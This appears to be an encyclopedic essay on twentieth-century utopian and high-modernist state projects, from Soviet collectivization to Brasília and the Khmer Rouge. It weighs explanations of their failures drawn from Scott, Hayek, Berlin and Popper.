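# High-modernist and utopian projects that imposed one conception of the good life

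## What the projects were and what they had in common

In the twentieth century, several governments tried to reorganize whole populations around one idea of how people should live. They moved peasants onto collective farms and into planned villages, built a capital city from nothing, outlawed the liquor trade, and ran campaigns to remake adults as a "new man" with different loyalties. Some of these projects ended in famine and mass death, others in disappointment, and historians, philosophers and social scientists still disagree about why.

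The American political scientist James C. Scott gave the outlook behind many of these projects its usual name, high modernism. *Authoritarian High Modernism*, a chapter of his book *Seeing Like a State* (1998), describes it as an inflated version of the nineteenth century's faith in science and industry, an extreme confidence that experts could redesign all of social life, including human nature, for the better. On Scott's account, European states mostly wanted revenue, grain and conscripts from their subjects until the nineteenth century, when officials came to treat the population's health, skills, morals and family life as things the state should improve for their own sake. Much of this did good. Doctors and public-health engineers had knowledge that could save millions of lives, and Scott concedes that his unsympathetic portrait is "grossly unfair" in this respect. The twentieth-century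 rulers he is concerned with went further and wanted to change "people's habits, work, living patterns, moral conduct, and worldview".

### The cases

Soviet collectivization replaced family farms with large collective ones. The government began using force in late 1929, and by the summer of 1932 more than 60 percent of rural households lived on collective farms, according to *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024). Joseph Stalin, the Soviet leader, described the life he had in mind for peasants in his *Speech Delivered at the First All-Union Congress of Collective Farm Shock Brigadiers* (1933). They would work in common, with tractors, for themselves, and free of landlords and kulaks, the Soviet label for peasants whom officials classed as rich and exploitative.

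American Prohibition was a constitutional ban on making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks. It applied to more than 100 million people from January 1920 until its repeal in December 1933. Its supporters' ideal was a sober, industrious citizen who brought his wages home, and many also thought drinking was a sin.

Two of the projects were in China. Thought reform was the Communist Party's programme of group study, criticism and confession, which was meant to make people put the collective before themselves and their families. The Party put most of the country's university teachers through it in 1951 and 1952, and millions more people went through it in study groups in workplaces and prisons. The Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958 and collapsed within about three years, sought to change people's surroundings. The Party gathered some 500 million villagers into "people's communes",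 where they farmed, smelted iron and for a time ate in mess halls, and promised them that communist abundance was only a few years away.

Brazil built its capital, Brasília, on a thinly populated inland plateau between 1956 and 1960, and planned it for about half a million residents. The city's designers wanted senior officials and their drivers to live in the same kind of apartment block, near schools and shops, and to travel by car instead of crowding into streets like those of Rio de Janeiro.

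In Tanzania, President Julius Nyerere's government resettled scattered rural families in planned villages, a policy known as villagization. Officials relied mostly on persuasion at first, but between 1973 and 1976 they moved at least five million people, often by force. Nyerere's ideal was *ujamaa*, Swahili for "familyhood". Neighbours would live and farm together, share what they grew, and have a school and a clinic within reach.

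The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled Cambodia from April 1975 to January 1979, emptied the capital of some two million people within days. It abolished money, markets and private property, suppressed religion, and set nearly everyone to work in rural cooperatives. Writers often call this attempt to restart society "Year Zero". The leaders' ideal was a collective peasant life without commerce, foreign influence or private family loyalty. Between 1.5 and 2 million of Cambodia's about eight million people died.

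Other projects were communes that people joined by choice, such as the Shaker villages of the United States and the kibbutzim of Israel, whose population passed 100,000. Their ideals were sometimes stricter than anything a government attempted. Shakers gave up sex as well as property, and in many early kibbutzim children slept in a children's house instead of with their parents. These communes are a useful comparison because adult members could leave without unbearable hardship.

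In each of the state projects, officials applied one pattern to many people who had not individually chosen it, and the pattern extended to parts of ordinary life such as where they slept, what they drank or whom they ate with. The projects differed greatly in how much force officials used. Brazil's government drew people to its new capital with jobs and housing, and American voters were able to undo Prohibition. Soviet, Chinese and Cambodian villagers had no comparable way to stop what was happening to them.

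"High modernism" fits the cases unevenly. Scott names Lenin, Nyerere and the architect Le Corbusier, whose ideas shaped Brasília, among its leading figures, but Prohibition owed at least as much to Protestant churches as to experts. The Khmer Rouge distrusted trained specialists and killed many of them, although few regimes have come closer to what Scott describes as wiping the slate clean and "beginning from zero". "Utopian" is a broader term that covers the cases Scott's does not.

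### Ends, means and resources

A government that wants people to live better can impose an end by deciding how they should live, for example in villages or without alcohol. It can impose a means, for example by telling farmers who already want a bigger harvest how to plant. Or it can supply resources, such as roads, clinics or fertilizer, and let people use them for their own purposes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* treats paternalism as interference with people, without their consent, for their own good, and uses road safety to distinguish means from ends. A weak paternalist will make a driver who prefers safety to convenience wear a seatbelt, because driving without one defeats the driver's own purpose. A strong paternalist will also make a motorcyclist wear a helmet when he really does prefer the wind in his hair, on the ground that this preference is mistaken.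 The difference affects how errors come to light. People can show an official who is wrong about means that his method did not serve their aims, but if he is wrong about ends, their protests count for much less, since he has already decided that what they want is a mistake.

Most of the projects mixed practical aims with a conception of how people should live. Stalin (1928) defended large farms almost entirely as a means of increasing the grain supply. He said the country had 15 to 16 million individual peasant farms before the First World War and now had 24 to 25 million. Small farms sent the least grain to market, while large ones could use machines, fertilizer and scientific methods. He added that large farms had these advantages whether landlords, kulaks or collectives ran them, so this argument alone gives no reason to prefer collective farms to other large ones. By February 1933 Stalin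 was presenting the collective farm as a new way of living. He rejected some peasants' wish to farm individually, without landlords, as a disguised road back to capitalism, saying "There is no third path." By this standard, a peasant who farmed his own plot was living wrongly even if he grew more grain, which had been the aim in 1928.

Stalin listed among the preconditions of collectivization a rule that only peasants united in collective farms could use tractors, and he boasted that the best land had gone to those farms too. Peasants who wanted to use a tractor had to accept life on a collective farm, so the tractors were a means of pressure as well as a resource. The schools, clinics and wells that Tanzanian officials promised to people who moved into villages may have worked the same way.

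Other projects mixed means and ends differently. Thought reform was almost entirely about imposing ends, since the Party wanted to change what people cared about. Brasília's planners designed the apartment blocks around their ideal of equality among neighbours, so anyone who needed a home in the city had to live with that ideal. Prohibition resembles what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls impure paternalism, in which the law restricts one group to protect another. It restricted brewers, distillers and saloon keepers to protect drinkers and their families. The ban served an end that drinkers already had if they wanted to stop and could not, but it imposed other people's ends on those who simply enjoyed beer.

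The largest cases are harder to draw lessons from because their motives were mixed. Imposing a means on someone is paternalistic only if it is for that person's benefit, and collectivization also served the state. Markevich and colleagues describe a government that aimed to take as much grain as it could from the countryside to feed the towns, to export, and to pay for rapid industrialization. Stalin's 1933 speech is weak evidence about motives, because he was addressing hand-picked activists in public, but it does show what the regime professed. This mattered because officials justified the seizures by the better life to come. Deaths that resulted from the drive to export grain are little evidence about whether a state can know and promote a good life.

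### State perfectionism

All these governments took for granted what philosophers call state perfectionism, the view that a state may promote some ways of living because they are better, whether or not its citizens agree. *Perfectionism* (2022), in the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics, adds that the state may also discourage ways of living that are worthless or bad.

The rival view is state neutrality, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) distinguishes several versions of it. One permits the state to promote the good only with the consent of the people under its authority, and another only with a consensus in society. A third forbids officials to justify what they do by appeal to ideals about which reasonable people disagree. State perfectionists reject all of these as general rules. The same law can satisfy one version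 and violate another. Prohibition needed the approval of two thirds of each house of Congress and three quarters of the states, so its defenders could at least claim something like a consensus, though not the consent of everyone subject to it.

"Perfectionism" is also the name of a theory of what makes a life go well for the person living it. *Prudential Perfectionism*, a 2024 article in the *Journal of the American Philosophical Association*, states the theory's core claim that the good for any creature is to flourish as the kind of creature it is, by developing and exercising its characteristic capacities with excellence. On this view, a cat does well by playing and catching birds, and a person by succeeding at projects and keeping up valued relationships. A standard objection is that the theory has trouble explaining why idle pleasures are good for us. An afternoon spent throwing cards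 into a hat seems good for the man who enjoys it, but it is hard to name the human excellence he is exercising.

That theory does not involve governments, and a person can hold either view without the other. Someone may believe that well-being consists in developing human capacities and still want the state to keep out of it, perhaps because many of these goods depend on self-direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody can compel another person to develop all her capacities. A state perfectionist may have no theory of human nature and work instead from a list of goods such as friendship, knowledge and the enjoyment of art.

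State perfectionism is also far milder than the list of cases suggests. A ministry that pays for an orchestra because it thinks music is worth having is acting on this principle. A state perfectionist need not believe in one best life either. Friendship and understanding may both be good without either being better than the other, and if so, many different lives are worth supporting. Stalin and the Khmer Rouge combined the principle with a single approved pattern of life and with violence. Their record counts against the principle itself only if the same faults appear when the pattern is looser and the methods are gentler.

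### What counts as failure

People who call these projects failures may mean that the planners missed their own aims, that the people affected ended up worse off, or that the planners violated those people's rights. All three criticisms apply to the Soviet case, but for different reasons.

The planners achieved only some of their aims. The state got most peasants into collective farms within three years, but it missed its aims for output. Markevich and colleagues estimate that Ukraine's grain harvest fell from 23.2 million tons in 1930 to 9.1 million in 1932. In his 1933 speech, Stalin set a further target of making every collective farmer prosperous within two or three years, and the regime fell far short of it.

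The welfare charge is far more serious. Estimates of deaths in the famine of 1932–33 range from 5 to 10.8 million across the Soviet Union. In the twentieth century, only China's famine of 1959–61, after the Great Leap Forward, killed more people. Deaths from starvation peaked in early 1933, when Stalin told an audience of collective farmers that their difficulties were "mere child's play" compared with what urban workers had endured after the revolution.

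Collectivization robbed some peasants and trapped others, which would have violated their rights even if the farms had doubled their output. In a December 1929 speech, *Stalin on the Liquidation of the Kulak*, Stalin called the expropriation of the kulaks "an integral part" of forming the collective farms, and he ruled out letting kulaks join. In January 1933, as Markevich and colleagues recount, Moscow ordered the borders of Ukraine and the North Caucasus closed to stop peasants from leaving.

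In other cases, one of the three charges can hold without the others. Brasília became a working capital, as its builders intended, so a critic has to show that the builders' social hopes failed or that residents lived worse there. Prohibition could have reduced drinking and still done more harm than good. Many people would be most disturbed by a thought-reform campaign that fully succeeded and produced sincere, contented converts, even though it might satisfy the planners and the converts themselves.

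Explanations of what went wrong differ. Scott largely blames planners' ignorance of what farmers and city dwellers knew from practice. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought the deeper error was believing in one true good that everyone's life ought to fit. Others blame power, especially that of rulers whom nobody could remove or refuse. If ignorance was the trouble, better-informed planners could have kept the same goals and authority and done well. If the idea of the good was at fault, better information would only have made them more efficient at imposing it. If power was the trouble, elections or the freedom to leave should have stopped the same plans early or limited them to the people who wanted them. Prohibition, which was subject to voters, and the communes, which had strict ideals but let members leave, make it possible to begin separating these explanations.

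## The explanation from missing local knowledge

In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott begins long before anyone proposed a "new man", with early modern European officials who knew very little about the people they governed. They did not know how many subjects they had, who held which field or what it yielded, so they often demanded too much and provoked flight or revolt. Over several centuries they imposed permanent surnames, standard weights and measures, censuses and land registers. These increased legibility, Scott's term for how easily a central authority can read, count and act on a society, usually after simplifying it.

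In a 2010 essay for Cato Unbound, an online magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, Scott illustrates legibility with a small road in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road because it takes them to Guilford, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. These names work for locals, but several other towns nearby also have a Durham Road, so an ambulance driver looking for an injured motorist needs the name on the state's maps, Route 77. Scott accepts simplifications of this kind, which he thinks modern welfare and public health depend on, but he objects to what officials sometimes do after making them.

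### The German forest

Scott's main illustration is the scientific forestry that officials in Prussia and Saxony developed between about 1765 and 1800. Their princes wanted a steady income from timber and feared a wood shortage, so the foresters looked for a way to calculate how much a forest could yield each year. One of them, Johann Gottlieb Beckmann, had assistants walk in a row through a sample plot, carrying nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They marked every tree with a nail, and Beckmann counted the leftover nails to work out how many trees of each size the plot held. Mathematicians calculated how much saleable wood a standard tree of each size contained. Foresters could then use tables based on these figures, along with field tests, to closely estimate the growth and yield of a whole forest.

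The tables covered little besides timber and firewood. They left out shrubs, insects and birds, as well as villagers' other uses of the forest. Villagers fed leaves and acorns to their animals, made medicines from bark and roots, and cut twigs for fences and bedding. Grewe (2011) adds in *Woodlands* that they also spread fallen leaves on their fields as fertilizer, and that in many regions these farm uses mattered to them almost more than felling trees.

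So far the foresters had only described the forest selectively, as any map does. Then they changed the forest to match the description in their tables. They cleared underbrush and dead wood and replaced the mixed, mostly broadleaf woods with straight rows of Norway spruce or Scotch pine, all the same age. Inexperienced crews could look after the new forest by following a few rules, and merchants received logs of uniform size.

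The first generation of trees, which could take eighty years to mature, was a great commercial success. It reversed the decline in the domestic wood supply, and foresters as far away as India and the United States took up the German model. The second generation grew less well, and Scott quotes an estimate that pure spruce lost 20 to 30 percent of its production over two or three generations. Underbrush and rotting wood in the older forest had sheltered the creatures that rebuild soil, and the first spruces had apparently grown so well because they were using up the fertility that forest had left. Trees of one age and species were also more vulnerable to storms and to the pests that specialize in them. German foresters eventually hung up nest boxes for birds that had lost their hollow trees, and bred ant colonies that local schoolchildren looked after.

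Scott thinks planned farms, villages and cities fail in the same way, which he explains with the example of a work-to-rule strike. Workers who do only what the rulebook requires can bring production almost to a halt, because it depends on improvisations that nobody could write down in full. Scott argues that a village plan, like a rulebook, works only as long as people keep doing useful things that it does not mention and may even forbid. If officials stop them, the plan fails. Similarly, the first crop in the forest depended on the old soil, which nobody had included in the accounts.

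### What forest historians dispute

Historians of forestry accept much of this. Hölzl and Oosthoek, in *State Forestry in Northern Europe*, describe modern forestry as a project to control land and people as well as to exploit resources. Grewe observes that sixteenth-century rulers who issued forest regulations full of complaints about deforestation were mainly trying to establish their authority over the woods.

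Forest historians question the idea that one powerful state imposed one design. Hölzl and Oosthoek point out that no German nation state existed until 1871, and that only the Nazis and the East German communists ever put forests under central administration. Many separate governments ran forestry, and some could barely enforce their own rules. Grewe finds that in many territories, fines for breaking forest laws brought in more money than wood sales did. Foresters often could not exclude farmers until industrialization had supplied coal, artificial fertilizer and other substitutes for what villagers took from the woods. In France and much of the Mediterranean, foresters also preferred tall timber but had to keep kinds of woodland that suited rural people. Scott concedes that villagers went on grazing animals and poaching firewood, and that no forest ever matched the plan. Grewe's evidence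 goes further, suggesting that force alone was often not enough to remake the forest.

Scholars also dispute the condition of the forests that the plantations replaced. Scott contrasts the plantations with diverse "old-growth" forest, but Kuester (2013), in *Contemporary research in forest history in Germany*, describes woodland that people had degraded since Roman times, especially in the Middle Ages. Scott himself notes that overcutting had damaged many of the old woods. According to Hölzl and Oosthoek, forest cover in European countries generally shrank until modern forestry arrived and then recovered, early in the case of the German states. That counts in the foresters' favour, although they may have exaggerated the emergency that justified their authority. Radkau (1996), in *Wood and Forestry in German History*, treats the environmental significance of the many alarms about a "wood famine"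 as an open question. A plantation that yields a quarter less than its remarkable first crop may still produce more timber than the overcut wood it replaced.

Scott says that the term *Waldsterben*, "forest death", entered German to describe the worst cases, but it makes the decline sound worse than his figures do. Most Germans know the word from the 1980s, when people feared that forests were dying, largely because of air pollution. Goethe-Institut's *The History of the German Forest* shows demonstrators forming a human chain against forest dieback in the Black Forest in 1986. The forests did not collapse, and Waldwissen's *Tree growth on the fast track* reports that later inventories point to faster growth, for reasons researchers still debate. Scott's warning about uniform stands has held up better. According to the Goethe-Institut, spruce in particular is now suffering from heat, drought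 and bark beetles, though a hotter climate also harms other trees.

Another objection is that the forest story is good evidence that planners can simplify a system they do not understand, but weaker evidence that the people living there had the missing knowledge. From the 1870s and 1880s, a movement of foresters in the German-speaking countries opposed single-species plantations and uniform rules for every site, fearing that they would exhaust the soil and reduce future harvests. In Sweden the forest scientist Henrik Hesselman, who also wanted higher yields, recommended mixed stands and treatment suited to each site, which he called rational management. These critics relied on soil science and ecology. Villagers certainly knew more than the foresters about the uses of a wood, but probably no one in 1800 could have explained how the soil renewed itself, and Scott says the process is still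 not fully understood.

### The conditions for disaster

Scott argues that a disaster on the scale of a famine, rather than a loss of timber, requires four conditions together. Officials must have ordered nature and society so that they can see and manage them. They must hold the high-modernist belief that science allows them to redesign social life. They need an authoritarian state that is willing and able to use all its coercive power for this purpose. Finally, civil society must be too weak to resist, typically after war, revolution or economic collapse. The chapter "Authoritarian High Modernism" lists only three conditions because it combines the first two. Separating them makes it clearer that a census or a land register is an ordinary tool of government that becomes dangerous only under certain governments.

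Scott says that even the utopian vision was not dangerous "in and of itself". Where planners had to negotiate with organized citizens, as in parliamentary countries, the same ambitions could lead to useful reform. He also denies making a general case against planning or the state. *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010), a discussion of the book, therefore reads it as an attack on authoritarian government, not on science. It draws the moderate lesson that planners should pay attention to local knowledge and let the people affected by a policy help design it.

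The four elements explain how a government comes to carry out a bad plan on a huge scale. Scott treats why the plan was bad as a separate question. Two of the four elements concern power, so he does not blame ignorance alone. But he thinks a plan that leaves out practical knowledge will work badly whoever carries it out. In a country with a free press and strong local associations, people would notice the failure sooner, before it did as much harm.

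### Knowledge that planners cannot collect

Scott's name for the knowledge that planners lack is metis, a classical Greek word long associated with the cunning of Odysseus. He uses it for practical skill and local know-how that people can gain only from experience. The economist J. Bradford DeLong, in his 1999 review of the book, gives modern examples. A supermarket cashier knows the flick of the wrist that makes the scanner read a bar code, a lecturer can tell when the audience has stopped following, and an experienced driver knows when it is too risky to cross a mountain pass.

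Such knowledge is hard to write down partly because circumstances vary so much. A rule has to state in advance which facts matter and what to do about them, while a good farmer responds to combinations of soil, weather and pests that nobody has listed and that may never recur exactly. Another reason is that skilled people often cannot say what they are doing. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example, from *Personal Knowledge* (1958), is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who begins to fall to one side keeps his balance by steering into a curve. A formula relates the curve to his speed and the angle of his lean, but hardly any cyclist knows it, and memorizing it would not teach a beginner to ride.

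The economist Friedrich Hayek had made a different argument in his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society". Socialist economists such as Oskar Lange held that a central planning board could imitate a market and correct its faults. Hayek replied that no board could ever have the necessary facts, because they exist only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by millions of people. A shipping agent, for instance, makes his living by knowing which vessel is about to sail half empty. If he reported this to a ministry, officials would average it with thousands of other reports, and the ship would have left before they could act.

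Hayek thought prices solve much of this problem. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it or switch to something else, although most of them know nothing about the mine. Each person acts on what he knows of his own situation and learns from the price the little he needs to know about everyone else's.

The shipping agent could put his knowledge into words, but planners cannot keep up with such facts because there are too many of them and they change too quickly. Faster communication would at least reduce that difficulty. It would not help planners learn what the cyclist knows, because he cannot put it into words. Scott's metis includes both kinds of knowledge, so better statistics would meet only part of his objection.

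Scott says that metis, or practical knowledge, often goes together with domination, monopoly and exclusion. Grewe's work on the forests supports this, since he finds that villagers with rights in the woods tried to keep newcomers from getting any. Scott also doesn't think that all metis is worth preserving. People who have matches don't need to know how to start a fire with flint, and few people miss scrubbing clothes on a stone in the river.

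### Hayek's priority and the question of markets

DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, complained that any economist would recognize Scott's main theme as the case that Hayek, Ludwig von Mises and other economists of the Austrian school had made against central planning before the Second World War. Yet the book's index had only a handful of entries for Hayek and none for Mises, and Scott never referred to the 1945 essay. DeLong, who describes himself as a liberal Keynesian and a social democrat, suspected that Scott was afraid of ending up on the same side as free-market conservatives.

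The complaint about missing references is well supported, but the motive is DeLong's guess. The two theories also differ more than his review allows. The political theorist Jacob Levy, an admirer of both men, points out in a letter to Cato Unbound that Hayek says less than Scott about how planners get around their ignorance. Scott's planners reshape society until they can understand it, and they often succeed well enough for their own purposes. This makes the problem worse in one respect, because an official who cannot learn how farmers manage their land can forbid their methods, and his records will then look complete.

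In the introduction to the book, Scott had explained why he distanced himself from Hayek. Large capitalist firms, he wrote, standardize and simplify as thoroughly as states do, except that for them "simplification must pay". DeLong called this claim "at best, undemonstrated". One of Scott's examples is the bland tomato that American growers bred for machine picking. DeLong answered that people buy it because it is cheap. He added that firms that try to turn their workers into automatons usually fail, and that competitors that value workers' skills take over the business.

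The argument continued in 2010 in Cato Unbound, which quoted the political scientist Henry Farrell, who took Scott's side. Farrell argued that small markets may pass on tacit knowledge, but that global trade requires standard grades of goods, which systematically destroy it. Timothy Lee, a technology writer at Cato, replied that any cooperation among many people means discarding some information. In his view, markets are better because rival standards can compete, so a grower can make money by offering a tastier tomato under a stricter standard.

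Scott granted that standardization can bring massive gains in wealth and freedom, but said that what matters is how much coercion it involves. His example of extreme coercion was the Dutch colonial government on Java, which assigned people of fluid and mixed customs to a "Chinese" category with its own courts, schools and headmen. After about sixty years, these people had come to think of themselves as Chinese. His example at the other extreme was language, which is highly standardized although no academy has ever managed to control how people speak. He placed English common law in between. He thought markets are often less free than their defenders suppose, because large firms use their wealth to obtain favourable laws and because a desperate person's consent means little. Someone in India who sells a kidney to buy food chooses voluntarily only "in the strictest sense".

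German forestry gives Scott some support here. Foresters worked for the state but sold timber on a market, and Scott says that commercial and bureaucratic thinking led them to the same methods. The plantations stayed profitable for most of a century, so competition did not correct the error during that time. Lee's remedy works well for tomatoes, which growers can change each season, but badly for a crop whose problems take eighty years to appear. Even so, Levy seems right that there is a large moral difference between a farmer who feels pressure to sell because land prices have risen and American Indians whom the Union Army drove off their land.

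In the same exchange, DeLong also questioned the value of being hard to govern. The Roman emperor Justinian complained in 542 that great landowners were hiring away his soldiers as private enforcers. The countryside was illegible to the emperor, which left tenants at the mercy of the landlords. DeLong concluded that local arrangements "perhaps" and "sometimes" protect people from an overbearing state. Scott agreed, and added that whether legibility is good or bad depends on the purpose it serves.

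### Ignorance of means or of ends

Scott's forest example supports the conclusion that planners do not know how to reach their goals, but not that they do not know which goals are good. The distinction matters because the projects in this history were supposed to give people better lives. The foresters wanted timber, and in the long run they got less of it than they had expected. Villagers lost their grazing and fodder much earlier, while the plantations were still a success, and ignorance does not explain that loss. Foresters knew that villagers used the woods, but they called this use "peripheral" and had people punished for it. A forester with a modern knowledge of soils would have planted mixed stands, but might have kept the villagers out just as firmly.

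Hayek comes closer to the question of ends when he says that society has to make the best use of its resources for "ends whose relative importance only" its individual members know. A planning board may know that people want both shoes and schoolbooks without knowing which this family would give up first. But Hayek's claim is about what people want and how much they want it, so a state perfectionist can accept it. He may know exactly how much a man values his evenings in the saloon and still think the man values them too highly.

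The knowledge argument also applies to questions that fall between means and ends, and it is stronger there than the forest example suggests. Even a correct general belief about the good leaves almost everything about a particular life undecided. If friendship is one of the best things in life, an official who accepts this still does not know which neighbours a woman gets on with, or whether moving her to a village would bring her company or take her away from her sister. Planners need this sort of knowledge to say what a good life would be for her, and it is as scattered and as hard to put into words as anything a farmer knows about his soil. The more exactly a plan lays down how people should live, the more of this knowledge the planner needs. The argument is therefore much stronger against assigning people to houses and work teams than against paying for an orchestra that people are free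 to ignore.

The explanation from missing local knowledge does not show that people judge their own lives correctly, which is a question for psychological evidence. Nor does it refute a ruler who understands what people want and rejects it, as Stalin did with the peasants who wished to farm individually. The peasants could have taught him much about growing grain, but their knowledge of farming could not have shown him that their way of life was acceptable.

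## The explanation from the idea of one true good

Isaiah Berlin thought the most dangerous reason a ruler could have for knowingly overruling people's wishes was a belief in one true good. He also thought a distorted idea of freedom made this belief much easier to act on. He argued this in his 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford, the source of the essay *Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin, 1969). He begins by imagining people who agree about the ends of life. They could disagree only about means, and "experts or machines" could settle those disagreements, as they do between engineers or doctors.

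Berlin grants that experts could settle every question of means once people agreed about ends. Scott and Hayek would not, because they doubt that a central office can collect the knowledge it needs to choose the means. Berlin objects to the assumption that people will one day agree about ends, which he finds in everyone who expects a revolution or the triumph of reason to turn political questions into technical ones.

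He also distinguishes two meanings of freedom. Negative liberty is the area in which a person can act without interference from others. Positive liberty is being one's own master, or at least having a share in governing oneself. A despot who mostly left his subjects alone would allow them plenty of negative liberty, although they had no say in who ruled them. A democracy could give its citizens a say and still interfere with them constantly.

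### From self-mastery to coercion

Berlin thinks positive liberty began as a decent ideal that many people came to use as an excuse for tyranny. He explains this change in five steps.

1. A person wants to be his own master and to act for his own reasons, not as other people's instrument. At this stage Berlin sees "no great logical distance" between positive and negative liberty.
2. He notices that his passions can enslave him too, and divides himself into a higher self that should rule and a lower self that should obey. Logic does not require this. Berlin calls it a historical fact that positive liberty has lent itself to such a split more easily than negative liberty has.
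3. He identifies the higher self with reason, and then with something larger than himself, such as a class, a nation or a church. This is also only a tendency. Berlin calls the move from the individual to the group "almost imperceptible", but a man who thinks reason should govern his appetites has no need to conclude that a party should govern him.
4. Other people claim to know what his higher self wants. This step is logical if reason gives everyone the same answers, because a wiser person could then work out what the man's own reason would tell him. Without that assumption it does not follow.
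5. These people redescribe coercion as liberation. They say that the man's real self already wants what they are forcing on him, so he is free even while he struggles. Berlin treats this as a fallacy, a "monstrous impersonation" that confuses what someone would choose if he were different with what he does choose.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* shows why the early steps can seem natural. A woman is driving through town, and nobody is blocking her way or telling her where to go. But she is addicted to cigarettes and is hurrying to the tobacconist before it closes, although she will probably miss a train to an appointment that matters to her. She would love to be rid of the craving, so it is tempting to say that her true self is the one who wants to keep the appointment. By the reasoning of step 5, an official who locked her in a room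 until the shop closed could then say that he had not restricted her freedom.

Berlin accepts that coercing people for the sake of justice or public health is sometimes right, and that it may even give them more liberty later. But an official who admits that he is coercing someone still has to show that the benefit is worth the loss. Once he accepts step 5, he has no loss to justify, and he can treat any protest as coming from the lower self. Berlin quotes the German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte, who defended compulsion as a kind of education whose reasons the pupil would recognize later. On this view, a pupil who never recognizes them has not finished his education.

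Berlin judges the steps in the whole sequence to be "historically and psychologically intelligible", even if they are not valid. He concedes that the conclusion would perhaps follow if certain assumptions were true. Everyone would need to have the same true purpose, rational self-direction. The aims of all rational people would have to fit into one harmonious pattern, which some could see more clearly than others. All conflict would have to come from irrationality, so that fully rational people would obey the same laws willingly and be completely free in doing so. Berlin rejects these assumptions, and most of his case depends on whether he is right.

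The account is less secure as history. Berlin's evidence comes mainly from philosophers, including Rousseau, Kant, Fichte and Hegel, and hardly at all from government decisions. Dimova-Cookson's *Defending Isaiah Berlin's Distinctions between Negative and Positive Freedoms* supports the distinction itself but reports that many scholars find his link between positive freedom and totalitarian regimes rather tenuous. One reason for doubt is that Berlin attributes the same idea of a rational will within each person to the Victorian philosopher T. H. Green, whose liberalism he calls mild and humane. Stalin's 1933 speech also fits the account imperfectly. He told peasants that farming individually would lead back to capitalism, which is a claim about consequences. He was claiming to know their interests better than they did, as in step 4, but he did not need to say that they had secretly chosen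 the collective farm.

### Why monism makes sacrifice look cheap

The assumptions that Berlin rejects amount to value monism. *Unstable Equilibrium* (Cole, 2017) quotes a fuller definition from one of Berlin's later essays. A monist believes that every genuine question has one true answer, that there is a dependable way to find it, and that all the true answers fit together into a single whole.

In another passage that Cole quotes, Berlin explains how this belief can lead a ruler to justify any sacrifice. If a final solution would make mankind just, happy and creative forever, then for such an omelette "there is surely no limit to the number of eggs". A ruler who thinks that a million deaths now would make every later generation happy can always count enough later generations to outweigh the dead, because their number isn't fixed. He would reach the same answer if ten million had to die.

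The belief that all genuine goods are ultimately compatible makes sacrificing some of them seem even less serious. If the belief is true, a ruler who suspends mercy or free speech is only postponing them. Berlin adds that if good ends never conflicted, nobody would face a painful choice between them, and the freedom to choose would lose its central importance. A monist can therefore think that people will soon have little need for the freedom he takes away.

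This reasoning also requires the ruler to be confident that his plan will work and that its results will last. A monist who doubted either would have to be careful with other people's lives. Berlin separately attacks the belief that the results will last, in a passage that Cole quotes. He argues that when children have the freedom and comfort their grandparents longed for, the solutions to the old problems have created new ones, and that this goes on forever.

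Berlin's own view, value pluralism, is that there are many genuine goods and that some of them conflict. He appeals to ordinary experience, in which strict justice is sometimes incompatible with mercy and telling the truth can be cruel. People who have to choose between such goods feel that they lose something whichever they pick, and Berlin thinks only a prior faith in cosmic harmony could persuade them that they are wrong. He also thinks that all human beings share certain needs, and that torture or punishment without trial is wrong whatever the law permits, so he does not regard values as a matter of taste.

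Berlin calls the belief in a final harmony "demonstrably false", but his arguments do not prove it false. A monist can answer that many conflicts come from scarcity. A family that has to choose between paying for a doctor and paying for a school could have both if it had more money. Berlin's better examples are conflicts that wealth would not remove, such as that of the judge who cannot both pardon a guilty man and punish him as he deserves. A utilitarian will still say that the judge should do whatever produces the most happiness. Berlin complains that this turns moral decisions into something "a slide rule could, in principle, perform", which describes the utilitarian view fairly but does not refute it.

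His warning to planners would apply even if some common scale existed. A planner who accepted that real goods conflict would still have to count what he destroyed as a loss.

### Popper's two kinds of engineering

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a related warning in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that does not depend on showing that goods conflict. He contrasted the utopian engineer, who starts with a blueprint of the ideal society and rebuilds everything to match it, with the piecemeal engineer, who fights "the greatest and most urgent evils of society" and changes one institution at a time. A piecemeal engineer might, for example, introduce unemployment insurance or reform the schools.

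Popper objects to the utopian method partly because there is no rational way to settle disputes about the ideal. *Utopia and Violence* compares such disputes to those between religions. Science can determine whether a dam will hold but not which society is best, so a utopian who cannot persuade his rivals has to suppress them. The problem is worse when projects take a long time. Alexander (2024), in *We can work it out*, gives the example of London's Elizabeth Line, a single railway first proposed in 1919 and opened in 2022. Rebuilding a society would take generations, and each new leader might reject the last one's blueprint and start again. This objection applies even if one true ideal exists, provided that nobody can prove what it is.

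Popper also thought that reformers cannot learn from a change they make everywhere at once. If a government changes who owns the land, what farmers plant and how much it pays for grain, all in the same year and in every district, and the harvest then falls, nobody can tell which change was to blame. No unchanged district is left for comparison. To finish the plan, the government also has to ignore complaints from the people who could report what went wrong.

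Alexander finds a gap in this argument. Popper wrote of the facts that utopian engineers would need, "We cannot possess such knowledge", but his only reason was that nobody had enough experience of planning on that scale, which could be a reason to try it and gain the experience. Alexander answers that the Soviet Union tried for decades, and that its failure supports Popper's conclusion better than Popper's own reasoning does. For example, if the Soviet plan called for 1,000 coffins in an area and only 800 people died, the undertakers still had to make the other 200.

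Alexander mainly objects that Popper leaves out everything between mending one institution and rebuilding them all. He compares possible societies to a range of hills, where height stands for how well a society does. A reformer who only walks uphill will stop at the top of the nearest hill, even if a much higher one is across the valley. Problems that affect each other may therefore need a joint solution that makes some things worse for a while. Alexander cites Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal in the United States and the reforms of Clement Attlee's postwar government in Britain.

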